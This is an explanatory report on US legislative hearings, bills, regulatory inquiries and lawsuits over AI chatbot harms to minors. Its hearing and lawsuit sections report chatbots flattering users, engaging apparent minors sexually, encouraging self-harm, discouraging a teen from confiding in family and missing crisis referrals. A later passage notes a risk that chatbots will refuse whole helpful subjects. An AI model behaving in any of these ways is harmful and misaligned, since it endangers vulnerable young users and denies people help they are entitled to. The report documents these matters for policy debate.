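# Government pressure on AI companies over chatbot harms, and the voluntary guardrails that followed

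## What harms are at issue, and what makes a guardrail voluntary?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program built on a language model that holds a conversation with a user. Since 2024, American families have sued chatbot makers over the deaths of teenagers, and senators, federal regulators and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers, who can investigate and sue companies under consumer-protection law) have demanded changes. The companies responded with guardrails, which are product measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as refusals, age checks, referrals to crisis lines and alerts to parents. They adopted most of these before any law required them. A guardrail is voluntary if no statute, court order or settlement obliges the company to keep it. This includes guardrails added under public pressure, such as parental controls introduced days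 after a widely reported lawsuit.

Much of the dispute concerns companion chatbots, which people use, or companies design, for friendship, romance or role-play. The standard example is Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. The category is hard to define, because a teenager can confide in a homework assistant too. California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defined them as systems with human-like responses that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a friend, but people can arguably use it as one. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a note to clients, *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, that the wording might cover ordinary website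 chatbots and virtual assistants. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, read the exemptions as covering customer service, technical support and similar single-interaction bots. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users does not clearly fit either the definition or the exemptions.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them, so the model tends to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a parent will often get sympathy and agreement, at any hour and with no risk of gossip.

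Memory strengthens the effect. When a chatbot stores details from earlier chats and uses them in later ones, the user no longer has to explain who their friends are or what happened last week. Companies also give chatbots names, voices and personalities. Keesing and Sunderland write in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that early research suggests these choices increase trust and emotional attachment, especially among the young. Both work for Issue One, a group that campaigns for technology regulation.

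In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee for the American Psychological Association, Prinstein (2025) said that people go through more developmental change between the ages of about 10 and 25 than at any other time except infancy. He argued that young people learn social skills from other people, and that a chatbot that stands in for those people may change what they learn.

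### How many minors use them

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a national survey by a child-advocacy group, found that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot. The share was 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an advocacy group's case for regulating chatbots, uses a larger figure from the same survey, 86%, to convey the scale of potential harm. That figure covers any contact with AI, including the summaries that search engines place above their results, so 67% is the right figure for chatbot use.

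Other surveys differ in their questions and respondents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a second Common Sense survey, about use in free time. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, left out children under 13. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers only mental health advice and includes young adults. The highest figure, 90%, comes from a survey by The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, and is cited in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The charity surveyed students at schools and districts already enrolled with it, so the figure is a poor guide to the country as a whole.

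| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | Ever used an AI chatbot | 67% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, published October 2026 | Ever used AI in free time | 65% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Use chatbots | 64% |
| McClain and colleagues | The same teens | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
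| RAND | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Used a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| The Jed Foundation | More than 5,500 students in 21 schools and districts, October 2025 to April 2026 | Ever used an AI chatbot | 90% |

Figures for intimate use vary far more than those for overall use. Pew's figure is 12%, while Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and Keesing and Sunderland cite an earlier Common Sense finding that 72% of teenagers had tried an "AI companion". Differences in wording probably explain most of that spread, since talking to a chatbot about one's feelings is a much broader category than going to it for support.

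Even the low estimates imply that millions of young people have sought such advice, and the practice is growing. RAND's figure rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, and RAND estimates that the newer figure represents about 8.2 million people. Of those who had sought advice, 63% had told nobody, which could weaken any guardrail that relies on parents to notice trouble.

### Five alleged harms

The evidence is firmest for sexualised conversation with minors, because an outsider can pose as a child and record what the chatbot writes. Keesing and Sunderland summarise a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Meta's official chatbot, and many that users had built on Meta's platform, readily entered sexually explicit exchanges with users who presented themselves as minors. They also cite internal Meta documents that permitted chatbots to describe children in eroticised terms. Such findings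 date quickly, however. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that ChatGPT's new teen mode kept refusing explicit sexual role-play during testing.

Encouragement of self-harm is the most serious accusation, and it rests largely on lawsuits. The families of Adam Raine, who was 16, and Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, allege that ChatGPT and a Character.AI character respectively contributed to their deaths. A court that lets such a claim proceed has not found it true. Independent testers have documented a narrower problem, the failure to direct people to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots recognised distress well but frequently did not refer the user to any resource. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT, after the launch of its teen mode, missed more than one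 in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted. Missing a referral is a serious fault in a product that so many distressed teenagers use, but it is different from encouraging self-harm.

The evidence on emotional dependence is mainly self-reported, and it is mixed. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 42% of children who use AI daily said that a month without it would be somewhat or very hard. That question covers homework help as well as friendship, so a more telling result is that a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, and that 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". Strong attachment seems real for some children but uncommon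 across the age group.

The evidence on reinforced delusions is the thinnest. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could plausibly reinforce a belief in a conspiracy or a secret mission by elaborating on it when a friend would have questioned it. What is known about how often this happens comes largely from press reports of individual crises. ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* describes an analysis of 36 reported mental health crises linked to chatbots, which found that news coverage concentrates on suicide and psychiatric hospitalisation and may overstate the risk.

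Some chatbots also act as therapists, and advocates object that they hold no licence and answer to no professional body. According to PhillyVoice, a Brown University study concluded that chatbots "systematically violate" the ethical standards of psychologists by creating a false sense of empathy, reinforcing users' negative views of themselves and handling crises badly. A chatbot that falsely claims a licence clearly deceives the user. It is harder to classify a chatbot that only gives advice about sadness, though such conversations are surely far more common.

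### What research leaves open about causes

A saved transcript can show what a chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Counting the cases in which a person used a chatbot can't establish cause on its own either. When two-thirds of an age group uses a product, many of the young people who come to harm will have used it, whether or not it played a part.

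Surveys have found an association between AI use and distress. Students in the Jed survey who turned to AI in emotional distress also reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to the distress or distressed students turned to AI more often. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Its researchers had the same difficulty determining cause, and explained how AI use could lead to loneliness and how loneliness could lead to AI use.

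The benefits are just as hard to establish. In the RAND survey, 92% of those who had sought advice from chatbots called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers said this might reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), a separate national study, found mixed reactions among young people with mental health struggles who had used AI for support.

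It is therefore debatable how much proof a government should wait for before acting. Prinstein acknowledged that technology is moving faster than research and that some of the papers he cited were preliminary. But he urged Congress to act because decades of work on child development already identify the risks. This is a reasonable argument for precaution given the stakes, but the causal evidence is still missing.

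### From product setting to statute

Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote on 30 November 2026 that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. Most guardrails therefore rest on something weaker than a federal statute, and how binding they are depends on who can object when a company decides to change or drop them.

An unannounced product setting doesn't commit a company to keeping it. OpenAI tells parents that they may receive safety notifications in "limited high-risk situations", but the Youth AI Safety Institute had to infer from experiments what triggers one. Its testers got alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggests that the trigger depends on accumulated history. If OpenAI changed the trigger, parents would have no obvious way to know.

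A public promise gives outsiders a standard to check. OpenAI has published rules for users under 18 under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. The company can change these rules at any time, but while they are in force, journalists can test the product against them, and an attorney general may argue that a false assurance deceived consumers. Utah made roughly this argument in its 2025 suit against Snap, the maker of Snapchat. According to Keesing and Sunderland, the state accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its platform while releasing experimental AI to young users.

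Under an industry code, several companies accept the same standard, and rivals gain a reason to watch each other. The closest example in AI is the set of commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023, including a pledge to test systems before release. The commitments were general, and there was no penalty for breaking them. According to a count cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the companies have kept only half of them.

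A settlement or consent order makes a company's promise legally enforceable by a particular party. Suppose a company ends a state's lawsuit by agreeing to keep minors out of romantic role-play. If it later lets minors use the feature again, the state can go back to court to enforce the agreement, and if a judge has entered the terms as an order, the company risks contempt or fines. The agreement does not stop competitors from offering minors the same feature.

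New York passed rules for companion chatbots in 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes, and California followed that October. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to maintain and publish a procedure for referring users to crisis services, and it lets anyone injured by a violation sue. Most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins in July 2027. A crisis referral that a company first added by choice may therefore now be a legal duty in California but still voluntary in a state with no such law.

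### The instruments of pressure

Officials and families have seven main ways to push a company up that scale. Several can force it to hand over information, which does not by itself require it to change a product. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection regulator, ordered seven companies to explain their treatment of children, using its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025).

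- Hearing: legislators question witnesses in public and put their answers on the record.
- Letter: officials ask for explanations or changes, usually by a deadline that they cannot enforce.
- Subpoena: a legislature, agency or court demands documents or testimony, with legal consequences for refusal.
- Draft bill: legislators publish the rule that they may impose, which binds nobody until it passes.
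- Information order: a regulator compels written answers about how a company runs its business.
- State investigation: an attorney general gathers evidence and may then sue, settle or close the matter.
- Lawsuit: a family or a government asks a court for money, a change to the product, or both.

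## How has Congress pressed the companies, and why is there still no federal chatbot law?

Since August 2025, members of Congress have questioned witnesses, demanded internal documents from five companies and sent several bills out of committee, some unanimously. None had become law by the end of November 2026. Republicans and Democrats broadly agree that chatbots should not make romantic advances toward children or encourage them to hurt themselves, but they have not agreed on what companies owe children in general, whether adults should have to prove their age, or what should happen to existing state laws.

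### What a committee can do without passing a law

A congressional committee cannot order a company to change its product, but it can make the company's conduct public. A witness who lies under oath at a hearing risks prosecution. If a company declines an invitation to testify, the committee can issue a subpoena. Chairs tend to start with a letter, however, because a subpoena takes a formal decision and enforcing it against a company that resists can mean a long court fight.

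A company that receives a congressional letter asking for documents knows that a subpoena may follow, and it could face an obstruction charge if it then destroys records. After a hearing, senators can also send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and publish the answers. The answers are often more useful than the hearing, where each senator has only a few minutes.

The committee can also press companies through legislation. At a session called a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. By then a company's lawyers have a specific text, so they can estimate what it would cost and advise whether to comply early, lobby for changes or wait.

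### The Meta inquiry

The first congressional investigation focused specifically on chatbots and children began with a leaked internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters described it on 14 August 2025 in a story that Dawn carried as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child but ruled out describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

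Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced that policy unevenly. Meta declined to release the revised rules.

This is stronger evidence than most of what critics have brought against chatbot makers, because Meta admitted that the document was real. It shows what the company had approved on paper, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations with actual children. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal behaviour.

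Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an investigation the next day. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Mark Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records, including messages on personal devices used for work, and to hand over documents by 19 September. He asked for every draft of the standards and records showing who had changed them, when and why. He also asked how Meta blocked romantic exchanges with users under 18, and what it did when it did not know a user's age.

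The request with the most legal potential came from Hawley, who asked Meta for its internal risk reviews and incident logs, and separately for what it had told users, advertisers, app stores, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors. If the reviews contradicted those statements, Meta could face a deception case.

*Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) reported on 20 August that a bipartisan group of other senators, including Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, had also written to the company. A month later Hawley widened the inquiry, and his office published a letter in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) demanding records from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap by 17 October. The letter offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for proprietary material. Such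 agreements make companies more willing to cooperate, but they also allow documents to shape a bill without parents being able to read them.

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

The subcommittee held a hearing between the two rounds of letters. According to the official record, Hawley had invited company representatives and asked Zuckerberg directly to come or send someone. None of them attended. The five witnesses were three parents, a child-safety advocate and a psychologist.

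Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, testified that Character.AI's chatbots had sexually groomed him and that the app had no way to alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. Matthew Raine, Adam Raine's father, testified that Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and come to confide in it, and that it had discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. A Texas mother, appearing as Jane Doe and telling her story publicly for the first time, said that Character.AI had encouraged her son to injure himself and had turned him against his parents. By the time she testified, he was living in a residential treatment centre.

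All three parents had sued, and all spoke under oath. Nobody was there to dispute their accounts, and the senators did not try to, though some details would have benefited from a challenge. Doe testified that Character.AI had pushed her case into private arbitration, arguing that a contract her son accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100. Hawley then described the $100 as an offer, and she agreed. The company's lawyers would surely have pointed out that a claimed limit on liability is not an offer to settle.

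The closest thing to a company defence came when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, read out an unnamed Meta spokesman's earlier reply to reports of sexual chats with minors. The spokesman had called the scenario "so manufactured" that it was "hypothetical". Testers who set out to provoke a chatbot may reveal little about ordinary use, but this objection carried less weight after the Reuters report, because Meta's own staff had thought such conversations likely enough to write rules for them.

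The witnesses asked Congress for rather different things:

- Doe wanted independent certification of chatbots before release, and the right to bring a case in open court instead of in arbitration.
- Garcia wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots in their current form, and the release of the companies' own research.
- Raine called parental controls the bare minimum. He wanted chatbots to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm with a minor, and wanted OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used, if it could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe.
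- Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media asked for age checks, a ban on companion chatbots for minors, mandatory safety tests, legal liability and protection for state laws.
- Prinstein, for the American Psychological Association, asked for privacy by default, repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human and a ban on chatbots posing as psychologists.

Several senators were more interested in liability than in design rules. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm caused by their systems. Hawley said companies would not change until they faced a jury. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes and argued that companies were blaming parents for a fault in the product.

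The companies gave up a chance to reply by staying away, but they also avoided questions under oath. The record lists written answers to follow-up questions from all five witnesses but none from the companies. Blackburn raised the possibility of a subpoena, and Hawley told executives to come and defend their products under oath. He also held up a statement on teen safety that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published that morning, and said the companies could not be trusted to keep such promises.

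### The GUARD Act

Six weeks later, on 28 October 2025, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. It is the bill that has come closest to what Garcia and Torney had asked for. In 2026 Hawley proposed a substitute text that changed the bill's details, published as the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026).

To enforce the ban, a company would have to freeze every existing companion chatbot account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. Users could unfreeze their accounts only by showing they were adults, for instance with a government ID, a bank record or a phone account that already carried a verified age. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. New users would go through the same check, and the company would have to repeat it periodically. Anyone the check identified as a minor would lose access.

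The GUARD Act substitute covers any chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also keeps expressing affection, takes part in conversations involving the user's "emotional disclosures", or presents itself as a character or a sentient being. Character.AI plainly fits this definition, but ChatGPT is a borderline case, as it is under California's SB 243. If the act did cover ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to choose between barring all teenagers and making ChatGPT's replies less warm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the revised definition narrower than the original but "unclear at the margins".

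The bill would also require every general chatbot to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and would bar it from claiming to be a licensed professional. It would create two criminal offences. The first would apply to a company that offers a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second would cover chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or commit violence.

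Hawley's substitute raised the maximum fine but made the sexual offence harder to prove. The original text, which AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, set a maximum of $100,000 per offence and required only that a chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. The substitute sets the maximum at $250,000 but requires that the chatbot actually do what the offence describes. Almost any language model poses some risk of producing explicit text, so a prosecutor could have used the first version against nearly the whole industry.

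The substitute gives families no right to sue, which is surprising for a bill that grew out of the parents' testimony. A parent in Doe's position would still depend on existing law. The US attorney general could seek penalties of up to $250,000 per violation of the age-check, disclosure and access rules, and state attorneys general could seek court orders to stop violations.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents watching, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The vote was 22-0, and Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that House members introduced a bipartisan companion bill the same day. The Senate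 bill became ready for consideration by the full Senate on 11 May, the last step listed by Congress Docket, a bill tracker.

A place in that queue does not guarantee a vote, even for a bill with enough political appeal to clear committee 22-0. The majority leader, John Thune, decides how the Senate spends its time, and Hawley publicly demanded that he schedule a vote. A bill can pass faster by unanimous consent, but only if no senator objects. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, when Washington was arguing mainly about whether to slow the most advanced AI systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

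### Parental control instead of a ban

A second group of bills would let minors keep using chatbots under supervision. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package of children's online safety bills. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the package would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards and create "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's access to a chatbot. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that it contained four proposals.

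Family accounts probably come from the CHATBOT Act, which had drawn criticism for them a few days earlier. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) accepted that Congress should hold hearings on children's use of AI but objected to a single legal template for how families handle it. The objection has some force, because parents who want to supervise a 10-year-old closely may want to leave a 17-year-old alone, and a teenager in conflict with a parent may have good reason to seek advice privately. But the existing alternative is a set of controls that each company designs and can change at will.

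Two more Senate bills followed similar lines. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on 23 June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, prompted by children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. At the end of July, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, News 12 reported in *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

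On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act, a compromise package of child-safety provisions. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) called the vote overwhelming. The bill is the only one of these measures known to have passed a full chamber.

| Measure | Main approach | Furthest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans companion chatbots for minors and requires age verification | Senate calendar, 11 May 2026 |
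| House KIDS Act | Bundle of online safety rules without the Senate's duty of reasonable care | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
| Senate Commerce package | Duty of care for online platforms; family accounts for chatbots | Approved in committee, 5 August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety, privacy and parental control for chatbots | Introduced 23 June 2026 |
| Kim-Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romance or encouragement of self-harm | Announced 30 July 2026 |

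### The quarrel over a duty of care

The Commerce Committee's package and the House bill are stuck on a question that is mostly about social media. The Senate package centres on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blackburn and Blumenthal have promoted for years. It would place a duty of care on online platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors. At the 2025 hearing, Blumenthal said an earlier version had passed the Senate 91-3 and then stalled in the House, which he blamed on the technology industry.

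The KIDS Act leaves out that duty. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360, while House members told Bloomberg it was a significant step forward. Before the House voted, Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified the duty of care as the main point of difference. Hours after the vote, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described the competing Senate measure as the obstacle. When the Commerce Committee approved KOSA in August, Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) noted that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

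The choice would also matter for chatbots. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot every night for a month that she feels worthless. If a statute requires a crisis referral, the company complies by showing one. Under a duty of care, a court could also ask whether a reasonable company would have noticed the pattern, changed how the chatbot responded or alerted a parent. Lawmakers cannot list every way a new product might hurt a child, and a general duty covers the cases they missed.

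The same breadth is also the main argument against it. A company that can't tell what a court will consider reasonable may have its chatbot refuse whole subjects to be safe, including conversations that would have helped. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date quickly. Either approach is defensible, and so is combining them. But both chambers put their chatbot provisions into larger packages, so chatbot rules they might agree on have to wait until they also agree about Instagram and YouTube.

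### Age verification

The GUARD Act would make every adult who wants a companion chatbot prove their age, because companies can't exclude minors without identifying who is an adult. Industry and civil-liberties groups both criticize this requirement. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" before the April markup and warned that stores of identity data would attract criminals, Roll Call reported. EFF objected that millions of Americans lack current identification or a major bank account, and that others would give up a lawful service to keep their privacy.

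To address the security objection, Hawley's substitute would let companies collect only the data they need, require them to encrypt it in transit, and bar them from selling or sharing it. These rules would limit the damage a careless company could do, but they wouldn't help adults who have no suitable document.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that Congress is copying measures that failed on social media. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But controls for children also depend on knowing which users are children. A family account protects a child whose parent sets it up, but a 13-year-old who signs up alone and claims to be 20 may escape the controls. Supporters of parental controls have avoided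 the burden of verifying adults' ages partly by accepting that gap.

### What happens to state laws?

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the dispute with the most money and political capital behind it. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stronger protections, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The GUARD Act would set a floor by leaving in force any state law that is at least as protective. California's SB 243 lets injured people sue, which the GUARD Act does not, but it also lets minors use companion chatbots, so a court would have to decide which law is more protective.

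AI companies would generally prefer a federal ceiling on state rules. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children much better. A company could face several definitions of a companion chatbot at once, each with different disclosures, which would be harder for small developers than for OpenAI. But states have passed binding chatbot rules, while Congress has not. At the 2025 hearing Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that if Congress blocked the states while passing nothing itself, "we would basically have nothing". She asked whether any witness favoured that approach, and none did.

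In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws that conflict with national policy. The order told them not to propose displacing otherwise lawful state protections for children. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that by June 2026 the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free-speech groups objected.

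The trade would give KOSA's sponsors the bill they have sought for years and give the industry a single set of rules. But senators who already support KOSA would have to give up state laws that many of them also support. Congress would also have to define what counts as a child-safety law. SB 243's crisis-referral rule protects adults as well as teenagers, so a narrow exception for children could leave it unclear whether the rule would survive.

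Two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a milder version that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A time limit makes preemption easier to accept, since Congress would have to return to the subject. But three years is a long time for chatbots, given that ChatGPT was about six months old three years before the draft appeared.

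### After the November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 weakened the case for a deal on the White House's terms. Rijo (2026) judged in *Democrats win Congress* that the results had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the new Congress, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Opponents of preemption have little reason to concede in December, because they can probably block it once the new Congress begins in January.

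The outgoing Congress still had one likely way to pass online safety legislation: attaching it to the defence policy bill. Lawmakers pass that bill almost every year and often add unrelated measures, because few members want to vote against the whole. On 17 November senators still hoped to use it for online safety, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Any bill that does not pass both chambers before the new Congress convenes in January expires, and its sponsors must start again. This rule applies to the GUARD Act, despite its 22-0 vote, and to the KIDS Act, even though the House passed it.

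Democrats will not be able to legislate alone, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and the president can veto whatever passes. Investigations are easier, because a committee majority can usually authorise its own subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote on election night that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair when control changes hands, but his Democratic colleagues have mostly agreed with him on this subject. Companies may find it harder to refuse in 2027 than they did in 2025, when they could decline an invitation.

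## How do lawsuits change what companies do?

Families can sue chatbot makers without waiting for Congress to act, because tort law, which is mostly made by judges, already lets people recover money from whoever wrongfully harmed them. As of early December 2026, no jury is known to have decided a chatbot death case, so the suits have pressured companies mainly through the prospect of a verdict and the documents that courts can make them hand over.

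*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes plaintiffs as applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation, harm from a dangerous conversation. The main doctrine is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective design or a missing warning injures someone.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), makes seven legal claims, which overlap on purpose so that some can survive if a judge dismisses others.

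| Cause of action | What the Raines must show | What they could win |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | The design was defective and contributed substantially to Adam's death | Money for Adam's own losses |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew of or could have known of | The same |
| Negligence, design | OpenAI did not take reasonable care in designing ChatGPT | The same |
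| Negligence, failure to warn | A reasonable company would have warned users and parents | The same |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | A court order changing those practices |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongdoing caused the death | Money for the parents' own loss |
| Survival action | Adam would have had a claim had he lived | Money for what he suffered before he died, and punitive damages |

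Negligence depends on how the company behaved, but under strict liability even a careful company can lose if its product is defective.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability developed for physical goods such as cars and power tools, and it generally does not apply to services or to the ideas in a book. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines' first two claims fail, which is presumably why they hedged in their complaint by calling it a "mass-market product and/or product-like software".

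California's courts have not been very receptive to the argument that software like this is a product. In the state's litigation over social media and teenagers, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products under product liability law, though she let a negligence claim proceed. But in Garcia v. Character Technologies, the suit over Sewell Setzer III's death, a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

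That line is not always clear. A missing age check is a design choice, and a single cruel reply looks more like content. A model's general tendency to agree with its users is somewhere in between, because training produced it but users encounter it only in what the model writes. The Raines can fall back on a negligence claim, which does not require a product, though they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

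### Design defect and failure to warn

California has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It fails the second if its risks outweigh its benefits, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that they don't. The Raines invoke both tests.

The Raines argue that no ordinary consumer expects a homework assistant to become a minor's confidant and then encourage suicide. To show that OpenAI could have built something safer, they point to its own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted material outright. The Raines also allege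 that OpenAI gave the model conflicting instructions, telling it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well.

The complaint also cites figures that OpenAI published when it released a later model, GPT-5. On prompts seeking instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% in single-question tests but only 73.5% in longer conversations. These figures are harder for OpenAI to dismiss than most of the allegations because they are its own and Adam's conversations went on for months.

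OpenAI can reasonably argue that ending the conversation might protect one teenager but abandon another who, like most of the advice-seekers in RAND's survey, has told nobody else. A jury weighing risks against benefits would therefore need clinical evidence to decide whether a hard stop is safer than a conversation that keeps steering the user toward help.

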